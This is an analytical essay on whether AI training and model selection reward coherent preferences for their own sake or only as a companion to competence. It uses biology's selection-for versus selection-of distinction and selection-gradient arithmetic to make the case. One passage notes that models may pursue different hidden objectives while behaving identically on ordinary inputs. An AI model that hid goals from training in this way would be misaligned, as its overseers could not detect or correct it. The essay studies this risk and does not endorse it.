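# Is coherence selected for in AI development, or only carried along?

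## Coherent preferences and the filters that shape AI systems

In decision theory, an agent has coherent preferences when its choices all fit a single ranking of the options. People often fall short of this standard, and so do large language models, though stronger models fall short less often. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of imagined outcomes and required them to pick one from each pair. They then sampled outcomes three at a time and looked for preference cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. The chance of finding a cycle fell steeply as the models grew, to below 1 percent in the largest. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found the same decline in 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they picked.

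Developers do not usually score language models for cycles in their preferences. They train a model to predict text, then to give answers that people or automatic checkers approve, and they compare candidates on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Coherence may have spread because it helps models do well on what developers do score. It may instead have accompanied something else that helps, such as a fuller picture of the world, and contributed nothing itself. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober distinguished selection *for* a trait, where the trait itself causes its bearers' success, from selection *of* a trait, where a selection process makes the trait more common for whatever reason. The question for AI is whether training, testing and release ever select for coherence itself, or only for abilities that accompany it.

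### What coherent preferences require

Mazeika and colleagues drew their comparisons from 500 short texts, such as "You receive a kayak", "You receive a horse" and "You receive $10". Each prompt asked which of two states of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the letter A or B in reply. The researchers asked most questions ten times, and in both orders, because some models favour one letter whatever it stands for. This gave a probability for each pair. For example, a model might pick the kayak over the horse in 80 percent of attempts. "Prefer" here means a disposition to choose and implies nothing about feeling.

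Decision theory sets several requirements for such preferences, and an agent can meet some while failing others. *Completeness* requires that, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent between them. An agent fails this requirement if it has a gap, meaning a pair on which it has no view. A gap differs from indifference because someone indifferent between a kayak and a horse should take the kayak once it comes with an extra $10, but someone who cannot compare the two may still have no preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the harder example of choosing between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires anyone to rank those outcomes.

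A forced choice cannot reveal a gap in a model's preferences, because the model has to choose something. If preference is just choice, completeness then holds automatically. Mazeika and colleagues instead used a proxy for completeness, measuring how decisively a model chose and whether its choice survived a change in the order of the options. This test does not distinguish indifference from a gap, since either could keep a pair at fifty-fifty.

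*Transitivity* requires that an agent who prefers x to y, and y to z, also prefers x to z. Suppose a model chooses a kayak over a horse, the horse over $10, and $10 over the kayak. No set of numbers can represent how much it values each option, because the kayak's number would have to exceed the horse's, the horse's would have to exceed the number for $10, and that number would have to exceed the kayak's. An agent with these preferences will also pay to trade around the cycle and end up where it began, which decision theorists call a money pump. For a finite set of options, a standard theorem says that a *utility function*, an assignment of numbers in which the preferred option always gets the higher one, exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. The numbers represent only the order of the preferences, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 are equivalent to scores of 100, 2 and 1.

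Three options give three pairs, and so eight possible patterns of answers, two of which are circular. A model that answered at random would therefore produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, which is the baseline for judging the 1 percent figure. Cycles can also arise without a circular preference. Mazeika and colleagues fit each model's answers to a formula that gives every outcome an average utility plus some random scatter, so the chance of choosing x over y grows with the distance between their averages. If three outcomes are one unit apart and the scatter in each comparison has a standard deviation of one unit, the model picks the better of two neighbours about 84 percent of the time, and the best over the worst about 98 percent of the time. If its answers are independent, about 4 percent of triples are still circular, even though all the answers come from a single ranking.

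*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes how a model can give cyclic answers by mixing two consistent rankings, such as A, B, C and B, C, A. If it uses the first ranking to compare A with B and the second to compare A with C, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that neither ranking contains. When each ranking is drawn half the time, this happens in one triple out of four, as often as if a coin flip decided each answer. A count of cycles therefore measures how well one ranking describes a model's pooled answers, but doesn't show why the fit is poor.

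The *expected utility property* requires an agent to value a gamble at the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has utility 0, Cardiff has utility 1, and the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. This fixes the value of many other gambles. For example, a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam must be worth 3/8, the same as a ticket with a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam, so a traveller who strictly prefers one to the other violates the property.

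This is a stronger requirement than the other two. An agent who ranks every gamble by its worst prize has complete and transitive preferences, yet rates a 99 percent chance of Cardiff and a 1 percent chance of Amsterdam no higher than a guaranteed week in Amsterdam. No assignment of utilities to the three cities produces that pattern by averaging. Mazeika and colleagues tested language models for this property by asking them to choose among gambles as well as plain outcomes, then measuring how far the utility of each gamble lay from the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities.

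All of these requirements assume a fixed list of outcomes, and a model can be incoherent only once someone has chosen that list. Katja Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) repeats the AI researcher Rohin Shah's observation that any history of behaviour is coherent, because some utility function ranks that history above all others. For example, a model that always replies "A" has perfectly coherent preferences if the outcomes are the letters. If the outcomes are kayaks and horses, averaging over both orders makes every answer a fifty-fifty split, and the model scores no better than a coin flip.

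### Three meanings of coherence

AI researchers use "coherence" for at least three properties, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. One is the property just defined, consistency in what a model prefers. Those preferences can be stated or revealed. *Stated* preferences are what a model says it would choose. Mazeika and colleagues mainly collected these, without carrying out the choices. *Revealed* preferences are what a model chooses when it must act on the choice. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a model picks one of two options and then has to do it, such as alphabetizing a shorter or a longer list, or answering one of two questions from Quora.

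Whether a model steadily pursues one goal within a task is a separate question, which Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) study through the model's mistakes in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ask a model the same question at least 30 times and divide its error into bias, which repeats across attempts, and variance, which comes from differences between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is variance as a share of total error. Suppose the right answer is 10 and error means squared distance from it. A model that always says 13 has an error of 9, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that says 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an error of 9, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error is variance and its error-incoherence is 1. If a model's answers are split evenly between 11 and 15, bias contributes 9 and variance 4, so its error-incoherence is 4/13, or about 0.31.

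Error-incoherence is a share of a model's total error, so it can rise even as the model makes fewer mistakes. It also depends on a target that the researchers supply. A low value means that the model errs in a consistent direction, as we would expect from an agent that has the wrong goal or one that has misremembered a fact.

In the remaining and broadest sense, coherence means having the same goals across unrelated situations. Grace counts "behaving similarly across situations" among the signs of what people intuitively call goal-directed behaviour. A model would show this kind of coherence if it guarded a stranger's privacy both when writing a database program and when drafting a letter of complaint, without being instructed to in either case. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points to a contrary case, in which personas (the characters that models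 present to their users) drift during long conversations.

A chess program pursues one goal from the first move to the last but has no preferences about anything outside chess. A language model could rank all 500 outcomes without cycles and still lose track of its goal halfway through a programming job. It could also finish every job it started while pursuing quite different goals in each. Whether these properties occur together in practice is an empirical question, because the answer does not follow from their definitions.

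### The filters, in order

A *filter* is any step in AI development that keeps some variants and discards or alters others according to a criterion. Biologists would hesitate to use one word for both discarding and altering. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares the training of a single model to the growth of one organism, and the choices of developers, customers and regulators to the evolutionary forces that decide which organisms survive and reproduce. Both training and these choices can make a trait more common among the models in use, but each can respond only to the information that reaches it.

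The first filter is **pretraining**. A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The *loss* measures how bad the prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1 percent gives a loss of 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of their models' construction in *Olmo 3*, and trained the smaller of their two models on 5.9 trillion tokens in this way. The only information this filter uses is the probability the model gave to each token that came next.

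**Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning** turn the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning the loss stays the same, but the text now consists of example answers to users' requests. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one ranked above the other, and shifts the weights towards the higher-ranked one. The preference in the name is that of whoever or whatever ranked the pair, not the model's own. In reinforcement learning the model makes its own attempts, and each receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the result was. Training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

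At this stage, the model receives a sample answer, a verdict on which of two answers is better, or a score for an attempt. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) condenses these scores into a "reward frequency", which records how often each action earns a reward in each situation, but not who judged it or by what standard. In a sandbox, a closed practice environment, the scorer may check only whether the model completed the task.

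The claim that nobody scores coherence has an exception. Jhaveri and colleagues list several recent projects that train models to behave identically when prompts differ only in some irrelevant cue. These projects score a form of consistency, but they don't score circular preferences, since a model could give the same three circular answers under every wording.

The next filter is the **choice among checkpoints**, which overlaps with training itself. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment in training. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses a small model, OLMo 2 7B, with four public checkpoints, saved after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and a final round of reinforcement learning. Developers make many more checkpoints than they publish. For the supervised stage of their larger model, Ettinger and colleagues trained four versions in parallel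 for 36 hours, each with a different learning rate (the size of the steps that gradient descent takes), then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. Developers choose training recipes the same way, testing mixtures of data on small models before training the large one. They base these choices on benchmark scores, which in the Olmo project cover mathematics, reasoning, programming, instruction following, knowledge and chat.

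**Release** is a decision made by people who have the candidate model's benchmark results and safety tests. Some of them now also have a little information about its preferences. Wang and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards, the reports published with its models, describe revealed preferences for several versions of Claude along five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. These entries record which kinds of task a model favours, but a developer could read them without learning whether the model's choices fit one ranking. A reported measurement also becomes a release criterion only if someone would hold a model back because of it.

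**Use by customers** is the last filter and the least orderly. *Alignment by Socialization* gives examples in which an instance (one running copy of a model) gets a customer's next job after finishing one, or loses access to a platform after violating its rules. Over longer periods, users and developers drop whole models for ones that perform better in use, and regulators can ban a model. Customers learn whether the work got done and how well it served them, and platforms learn which rules an instance broke.

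## How biology separates selection for a trait from selection of it

Sober illustrated the difference between selection for a trait and selection of it with a child's toy in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), and used the toy again in replying to his critics in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010). The toy is a closed container of stacked disks, with large holes in the top disk and smaller holes in each one below. It holds balls of three sizes, each with its own colour. The largest are red, the medium ones yellow and the smallest green. When a player turns the toy upside down, shakes it, turns it back and shakes it again, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow balls settle in the middle and the green balls drop to the bottom.

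Suppose that reaching the bottom counts as success. The successful balls are all small and green, so there has been selection of small balls and selection of green balls. But a ball falls because it is narrower than the holes, whatever its colour. The toy contains no small red balls or large green ones, but a small red ball would also have reached the bottom, and a large green one would have stuck at the top. There has therefore been selection for small size but not for being green. If staying at the top counts as success instead, there is selection for large size, but still none for colour.

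Whether being small helps a ball depends on the holes. If all the disks had large holes, every ball would fall and being small would bring no advantage. Similarly, a trait that improves survival in one environment may do nothing in another.

### The definitions

Sober defines selection for a trait as occurring in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms in that population to reproduce more successfully. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) defines selection of a trait as meaning only that organisms with the trait have a higher average *fitness* (roughly, ability to survive and reproduce) than organisms without it. If offspring inherit the trait, it will then tend to become more common, whether or not the trait caused the advantage.

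In a hypothetical population, some animals have hearts, which pump blood and make a thumping noise, and others do not. Some generations later every animal has a heart, because animals that pumped blood survived and reproduced better. The animals that thumped also did better, since they were the same animals. There was selection of both traits, but selection only for pumping blood. Biologists call the noise a correlated trait, and philosophers who debate such cases often call it a free-rider.

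In Sober's definition, a trait is an *adaptation* for some task if it evolved because it was selected for performing that task. The heart is an adaptation for pumping blood, not for making noise. Because the definition depends on a trait's history, a trait can remain an adaptation after it stops being useful. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, give the example of the human appendix, which once housed bacteria that broke down cellulose for our ancestors and no longer improves anyone's fitness. A trait can also be useful now without having spread because of that use, so showing that it helps its bearers today is not enough to show that it is an adaptation.

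### Why traits occur together, and how to separate them

One source of correlated traits is *pleiotropy*, in which a single gene has several effects. Suppose a gene darkens a fruit fly's body and also makes its movements erratic, and that predators have trouble spotting dark flies against foliage. The gene will spread because of the colour, and erratic movement will spread with it. Another source is *linkage*. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome usually pass to the same offspring, so selection for one can make its neighbour more common, which biologists call genetic hitchhiking. In either case, the accompanying trait may be neutral or even harmful. Biologists have long known about such correlations. A review of *What Darwin Got Wrong* in Philosophy Now (2010) points out that Darwin wrote of "laws of correlation of growth".

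When two traits always occur together, counting survivors cannot show which one helped the animals survive. An experimenter can find out by removing one trait and leaving the other. For the heart, this would mean stopping some hearts from pumping while they still thump, and muffling others while they still pump. If the muffled animals thrive and those whose hearts cannot pump die, pumping is the trait that matters for survival.

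Geneticists do something similar when they disable, or knock out, particular genes. If two genes always occur together in the wild, Sober explains, researchers can knock out one, then the other, then both, and compare how well the animals survive and reproduce. If animals without the first gene do as badly as animals without either, and animals without the second do as well as normal ones, the benefit comes from the first gene.

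This only works if the manipulation changes nothing else that matters. A muffler that also slowed the heart would make the noise look useful. An experiment on living animals measures what helps them now, so applying the result to their ancestors requires assuming that the same causes were at work then. Biologists still think they have excellent evidence in some cases, and Sober mentions dark colouring in moths and resistance to the insecticide DDT in agricultural pests.

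### Can selection distinguish traits that always occur together?

In *Against Darwinism*, the philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor argued that the distinction is a problem for the theory of natural selection. One of his examples is a frog that snaps at flies. Nearly all the small dark things that move past the frog in its habitat are flies, so a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at dark specks will catch the same meals and leave the same number of offspring. Their results would differ only elsewhere, for instance in a place where most of the specks were pellets. Saying that there was selection for catching flies therefore implies something about such places, and Fodor doubted that natural selection could make a claim of that kind true.

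He contrasted natural selection with the way his grandmother breeds zinnias to sell at the market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price, because she has price in mind. If the zinnias with the best prices had short roots, she would breed those. Natural selection has nothing in mind, and writers who credit "Mother Nature" with preferences are describing a fiction.

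Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini developed this into the central argument of *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Sober reconstructs it for any two traits, T and T*, that occur in exactly the same organisms:

1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, certain claims about other circumstances must be true, such as that T would spread and T* would not if the two were uncorrelated.
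2. Such claims can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about which traits there is selection for.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about which traits there is selection for.
5. So there is never selection for T without selection for T*.

The conclusion implies that there is no fact about what traits are for, and that "there was selection for pumping blood but not for thumping" is false. This is stronger than the familiar complaint that biologists guess too freely about this. On this argument, there can be no general theory of adaptation.

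Sober agrees that natural selection is mindless and that claims about selection for a trait have implications for other circumstances, but he disagrees with Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini that there are no laws of selection. They argue that whether a trait helps depends too heavily on context for any law to cover it. Being big, for example, is not in general better than being small, since the world has many creatures of both kinds. But the gravitational force on the earth depends on the mass and distance of every other body, and there are still laws of gravity. A law about selection needs to specify the relevant circumstances, and Sober thinks comparisons like big against small look lawless because they don't.

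His example of a law that includes them is the biologist Ronald Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio. In a randomly mating population where sons and daughters take the same effort to rear, a surplus of males creates selection for producing daughters, because every offspring has exactly one father and one mother. If 60 males and 40 females produce 120 offspring, the males average two each and the females three. A parent who produces only daughters can therefore expect more grandchildren than a parent who spends the same effort on sons. The model refers to no particular species or place, and it allows predictions about populations that have never existed.

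Fisher's result is mathematical, and some philosophers reserve the word "law" for empirical discoveries. Sober thinks the argument fails whether or not mathematical results count as laws. If they do, there are laws about selection for a trait. If they do not, claims about what would happen in other circumstances do not need laws behind them, because Fisher's model supports such claims without being a law.

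Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also required that a law describe what all adaptations have in common. They compared adapting to getting rich. People get rich through inheritance, talent, luck or robbery, so there is little to say about getting rich in general. Sober agrees that selection for an even sex ratio and selection for altruism have little in common, but he denies that a theory must give a single condition for both. Physics has separate laws for gravitational and electrical forces, and one set of laws for how forces of any kind move a body. Evolutionary theory likewise has many models of how selection arises and a common account of its effects.

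Sober's opponents accepted that some explanations can be true without laws. They thought, for example, that Napoleon could have lost at Waterloo because rain had made the ground too muddy for a cavalry charge, even if there are no laws about mud or battles. Sober asks why "hearts spread because they pumped blood" could not be true in the same way.

They also argued, without appealing to laws, that selection cannot respond to the difference between a trait and its free-rider, because causes operate in the actual world and that difference depends on what would happen in other circumstances. But "she fell because she slipped on a banana" describes an actual event, even if it implies that she would have stayed upright had she not slipped.

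Both sides accept that scientists can separate causes from their companions. To find out what in a scotch on the rocks makes someone tipsy, they can test the whiskey without the ice, then iced water without the whiskey. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini used this example themselves, and in a letter reprinted in *In the TLS, F & P-P claim an “egregious misreading”* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010), they agreed that the selected-for traits are the ones that causally contribute to fitness. But they thought the theory still lacked a mechanism that leads from a trait's causing reproductive success to selection for that trait. Sober replies that these are the same fact by definition, just as being a bachelor is being an unmarried man, so there is no room for a mechanism between them.

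This reply seems right. If the heart's pumping kept animals alive and its noise did not, that is enough for there to have been selection for the pumping and not for the noise. Fodor later retreated from the stronger claim. In a recorded conversation with Sober in 2010, he denied that the book rules out selection for only one of two traits that always occur together, and said its thesis was that there can be no theory of selection for traits. Fisher's model is evidence against that thesis too.

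The same argument arose over the toy. Fodor had said that we know what the toy sorts for only because we know how it is built. Sober points out that Fodor thereby admits there is a fact about what it sorts for, and that nature contains mechanisms too. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini added that what a sieve sorts for depends on its user, since a cook sifting flour wants the smallest grains and a prospector panning for gold wants the largest. Sober had never denied this, because in his toy, too, the player decides whether the top or the bottom counts as success. But neither choice would make the toy sort by colour, and in nature there is no choice to make, because success means surviving and reproducing.

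The objection still holds as a point about evidence. As long as two traits occur in exactly the same organisms, one becomes more common whenever the other does, whichever of them is the cause, so a record of which organisms survived cannot show which trait was selected for. Finding out takes an experiment that separates the traits, or independent knowledge of how they work.

### When two descriptions do not compete

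Some descriptions of what was selected seem to conflict but may be compatible. Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths raised this problem in 1995, and Marc Artiga sets out and criticises their argument in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (2011). Their argument starts with the polar bear's coat, which is warm and heavy because it is thick. A warm, light coat would still have spread, but a heavy coat that was not warm would not have. By Sober's reasoning, there was selection for warmth but only selection of weight.

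Goode and Griffiths then made the same comparison between being warm and being fitness-enhancing. A warm coat that did not improve fitness would not have spread, but a coat that improved fitness without being warm would have. The same reasoning implies that there was no selection for warmth, which is absurd. It would also rule out selection for every other particular trait, since no trait spreads by selection unless it improves fitness.

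They argued that the comparison makes sense only between descriptions at the same level of explanation. Warmth competes with weight, but "fitness-enhancing" is a more general description of what the warm coat does, so it and "warm" can both be correct. They treated Fodor's frog similarly. A neuroanatomist may describe it as detecting small moving dark spots, an ecologist as detecting flies, and a population geneticist as detecting things that improve its fitness. They held that the frog's behaviour has no single correct description and that this is not a problem.

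Artiga accepts that some descriptions are related in this way. If a toy let through only red balls, it would be odd to ask whether there was selection for being red or for being coloured, since both are true. The comparison is also impossible, because a ball can't be red without having a colour. But a coat can be warm without improving fitness, as in a hot climate, and can improve fitness without being warm, perhaps by hiding the animal. Artiga concludes that being warm and improving fitness are not related as red and coloured are, and that Goode and Griffiths have not shown why comparing them should fail. He admits that this is an awkward example, because philosophers disagree about what kind of property fitness is. But he makes the same point about flies, food and dark specks, any of which can occur without the others.

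He argues instead that Sober's comparison separates a property that caused the result from one that did not, as with size and colour in the toy, whereas in the frog's case all the candidate properties were causes. The frog ate because flies looked like dark specks and because they were nutritious, and if either had been false, it would have starved. Removing one property at a time shows that each was needed, but it cannot show that only one of them was the real target of selection.

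This seems a better diagnosis than the appeal to levels, although Goode and Griffiths were right that a general description and a specific one can both be true. Before asking which of two traits was selected for, we should check that they are distinct traits and that they don't both cause success.

### Selection against a trait that spreads anyway

Correlated traits can also affect survival in opposite directions. Ciprian Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, revisits an example from Sober's 1984 book in which type A organisms are more vulnerable to disease and type B organisms are more vulnerable to predators. Suppose that 60 percent of type A survive disease and 90 percent of those survive predators, while for type B the figures are 90 percent and 60 percent. Then 54 percent of each type survive, so neither becomes more common. There is still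 selection for resistance to disease and for resistance to predators, but the effects cancel.

Some philosophers define natural selection as requiring differences in overall fitness, and on their definition no selection is taking place in this example. Jeler prefers definitions on which selection occurs whenever differences in a trait cause differences in reproductive success. These definitions fit the example, because type B would survive at a higher rate if its advantage against disease increased and nothing else changed. They also fit how biologists sometimes explain a lack of evolutionary change, as the result of selection in opposite directions.

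A harmful trait can spread if the balance shifts. Suppose that 80 percent of type B now escape predators instead of 60 percent. Type B is still more vulnerable to predators than type A, but 72 percent of type B survive overall, compared with 54 percent of type A. Type B becomes more common, and so does its greater vulnerability. There is selection of this vulnerability, despite selection against it, because type B's resistance to disease outweighs the harm.

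A laboratory study found a close balance of this kind in the water boatman *Sigara falleni*, an insect whose males have a broad, clawlike segment called a pala on each front leg. Jeler reports that the biologist Ulrika Candolin (2004) measured how body size and pala size affected mating when males competed by disrupting one another's attempts to mount females. Large bodies improved a male's mating success and large palae reduced it by a similar amount, but large males also tended to have large palae. When Candolin compared males by pala size alone, she found no significant difference in mating success. The disadvantage of large palae appeared only when she estimated each trait's effect with the other held constant.

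Candolin also found that large palae helped males attract females. Females favoured large males too, but only because those males tended to have large palae. One trait could therefore raise a male's success with females and lower it in competition with other males. If the two effects cancelled exactly, an experiment that only changed pala size would find no overall effect on mating success. Jeler argues that there would still be selection on the trait, and that definitions should allow for this by counting *contributing causes*. A trait is a contributing cause if it affects success by at least one route, even when its effect by another route cancels the first. To detect this, an experimenter would have to change pala size while holding constant a male's ability to compete with rivals, and then change it again while holding constant his ability to attract females.

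In the flour beetle *Gnatocerus cornutus*, the same genes help males and harm females. Males grow enlarged mandibles, which help them win fights and so gain mates. The genes behind large mandibles also produce small abdomens, which the female relatives of large-jawed males inherit without growing the mandibles. A small abdomen holds fewer eggs, and Harano and colleagues found in 2010, as Jeler recounts, that females with small abdomens had lower lifetime reproductive success. If the males' gain exactly matched the females' loss, small abdomens would stay as common as they were. If the males' gain were larger, small abdomens would spread through both sexes, even though their only direct effect in this account is to reduce the number of eggs a female can carry.

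## Applying the distinction to AI training, with the arithmetic

Natural selection needs individuals that differ, differences that affect how well they do, and offspring that resemble their parents. To ask whether AI development selects for coherent preferences, we first have to say what varies, what counts as success and what gets copied. These are easy to identify when people choose among finished models and harder to identify inside training.

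### Variants, success and copying

When developers choose among checkpoints, the checkpoints are the variants, a high benchmark score is success, and copying means starting the next stage of training from the chosen checkpoint's weights. At release, the variants are candidate models, and the provider literally copies the chosen one by running many instances of its weights. Among customers, the variants are rival models, and a model that people go on using gets more instances. Sober's definition applies to these filters almost unchanged, so there is selection for coherent preferences if having them causes people to keep or copy a model more often. Developers also copy recipes when they train a new model from scratch, reusing the data mixture and methods that worked last time but none of the old weights.

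Training usually involves one model. Gradient descent adjusts that model rather than producing competing models and keeping the best, so there are no models to discard and no offspring.

One response is to look for variants inside the model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, treats *cognitive patterns* as the variants. These are computations within the AI that influence its actions, such as a circuit that makes a robot reach for trash when it sees some. A pattern succeeds when the actions it favours earn reward, and it spreads by gaining influence, so that more of the model's behaviour depends on it. In principle, researchers could measure influence by disabling the pattern and recording how much the probabilities of the model's actions change. The essay offers this only as an illustration, since disabling part of a network may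 not remove anything meaningful.

Coherence is hard to fit into this scheme because it is a relation among many choices. Suppose one pattern determines the choice between kayaks and horses, another between horses and money, and a third between money and kayaks. Together they could produce a cycle of preferences, although none of them is incoherent. Selection for coherence would then have to mean either that a single pattern that ranks everything gains influence at the expense of the three narrow ones, or that reward adjusts the three until their choices are consistent.

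The persona is another candidate for the variant. *From personas to intentions* summarises a view that post-training selects and refines a persona the model has already learned. Training might then select a persona with one stable ranking over a fickle one. But the essay also warns that two systems can behave identically on almost every ordinary input while pursuing different objectives. They earn the same reward on those inputs, so training on them favours neither.

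The mathematics of the two processes is closer than their mechanics. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from an identity that biologists use to divide up any change in an average:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is a trait, z̄ is its average, and w is relative fitness, a variant's success divided by the average success. The covariance term is the change in z̄ that comes from some variants becoming more common than others, and the remaining term is the change that comes from the variants themselves changing. Suppose a developer has two checkpoints that score 0.4 and 0.6 on a coherence test, and keeps only the better one. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If further fine-tuning then lowers that checkpoint's score to 0.55, the overall change is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05.

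Frank shows that as variants cluster more tightly around a single point, the regression slopes that describe selection approach the gradients that describe learning. Both processes then fit one formula, in which change equals a force multiplied by a matrix that rescales it, plus terms for bias and noise. In natural selection, the matrix describes how traits vary together in the population, while in plain gradient descent it is a constant. Frank presents the formula as a way of dividing change into parts, "not an empirical hypothesis", so it isn't evidence that training resembles evolution in other respects. But it suggests that biologists' arithmetic for correlated traits has a counterpart in training.

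### The selection differential and the selection gradient

That arithmetic comes from *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983), which used multiple regression to estimate selection on several traits at once. Until then, field biologists had mostly estimated selection one trait at a time, according to *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023).

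The *selection differential* of a trait, s, is its average in the selected group minus its average in the whole population before selection. This equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. The *selection gradient*, β, is the slope of relative fitness against the trait when the other measured traits stay fixed. If P is the table of variances and covariances among the traits, then

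s = Pβ, and therefore β = P⁻¹s.

For a single trait i, the first equation gives s_i = Σ_j P_ij β_j. The trait's change is the effect of its own gradient plus the gradients of all other traits, each weighted by how strongly that trait varies with trait i.

Now take a large set of candidate models, and suppose that testers have measured each one's competence and the coherence of its preferences. Standardise both measures, so that each has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Let the correlation between them be 0.7, and let the gradients be 0.5 for competence and 0 for coherence. A model one standard deviation above the average in competence thus leaves 50 percent more copies than the average model, and among equally competent models, coherence makes no difference. Then

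s(competence) = 1 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.5
s(coherence) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.35

The filter responds only to competence, but average coherence still rises by 0.35 standard deviations because models one standard deviation above average in competence are, on average, 0.7 standard deviations above average in coherence. Someone who compared the surviving models with the original set would see a clear increase in coherence and might well conclude that the filter rewarded it.

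The inverse equation removes the part that competence accounts for. With two standardised traits and a correlation r, it becomes

β(coherence) = [s(coherence) − r × s(competence)] / (1 − r²)

which gives (0.35 − 0.7 × 0.5) / 0.51 = 0. For competence, the same formula with the traits exchanged gives (0.5 − 0.7 × 0.35) / 0.51 = 0.5. Both gradients come back as they were.

In real data, the differential and the gradient can even have opposite signs. After a storm on the shore of Lake Michigan, Arnold collected 94 bugs, 39 alive and 55 dead, and measured four parts of their bodies. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger 2017) reproduces the results. The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than the whole population, with a differential of −0.06 standard deviations. But the gradient for the thorax was 0.58, so of two bugs alike in the other measurements, the one with the larger thorax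 was more likely to live. The difference comes mostly from the wings. Selection strongly favoured small wings, with a gradient of −0.74, and bugs with large thoraxes tended to have large wings, with a correlation of 0.71. The wings therefore contribute −0.74 × 0.71 = −0.53 to the thorax's differential, and the other two measurements contribute about −0.12. Adding these to the thorax's own 0.58 gives −0.07, which matches the observed figure apart from rounding.

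*Selection and evolution of causally-covarying traits* (Morrissey 2014) notes that biologists commonly read the gradient as a measure of selection *for* a trait and the differential as a measure of selection *of* it. This is a useful first approximation, but it fails in cases that matter for AI.

### When two traits are nearly the same

Dividing by 1 − r² magnifies measurement errors when the correlation is high. Suppose researchers record a differential for coherence that is 0.02 too large. With a correlation of 0.7, they would estimate a gradient of 0.02 / 0.51 ≈ 0.04 for coherence and 0.47 for competence, close to the true values of 0 and 0.5. With a correlation of 0.99, the true differentials are 0.5 for competence and 0.495 for coherence, and the same error gives gradients of about 1.0 for coherence and −0.5 for competence. The researchers would conclude that the filter strongly favours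 coherence and penalises competence, when it actually selects only for competence.

Chance differences between samples do less damage than this, because when two traits are nearly identical and one differential is too high in a sample, the other usually is too. But the standard error of each gradient still grows in proportion to 1/√(1 − r²), which is 1.4 at a correlation of 0.7 and 7.1 at 0.99. Researchers would need about twice as many models at 0.7, and 50 times as many at 0.99, to estimate the gradients as precisely as for uncorrelated traits, and Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models.

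At a correlation of exactly 1, P has no inverse, and the equations determine only that the two gradients add up to 0.5. Gradients of 0.5 and 0, 0 and 0.5, or 0.25 and 0.25 all fit, so the equations can't show how selection is divided between the two traits, which is the same problem as in Fodor's frog example.

Biologists face milder versions of this problem in field studies. Morrissey (2014), in *In search of the best methods for multivariate selection analysis*, studied the survival of Soay sheep lambs on the Scottish island of Hirta. In years when the population crashed, lambs that were heavier or had longer legs or horns survived better. The regression could not identify which of these traits was responsible, partly because the samples were small (281 males and 117 females) and the traits were closely correlated. Morrissey warns against reading a table of non-significant gradients as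 a sign that there was no selection. Something caused the survivors to differ, but the analysis could not determine how much each trait contributed. A comparison of language models that found no significant gradient for either competence or coherence could be misread in the same way.

### What the next generation inherits

Selection changes a population within a generation. Whether the change lasts depends on inheritance, which is why Lande and Arnold kept selection apart from the response to it. For several traits at once, the expected response is

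Δz̄ = Gβ

an equation that Lande had published in 1979. G is the part of P that parents pass on through their genes. With a single trait, this reduces to the breeder's rule that the response equals the selection differential multiplied by the trait's heritability.

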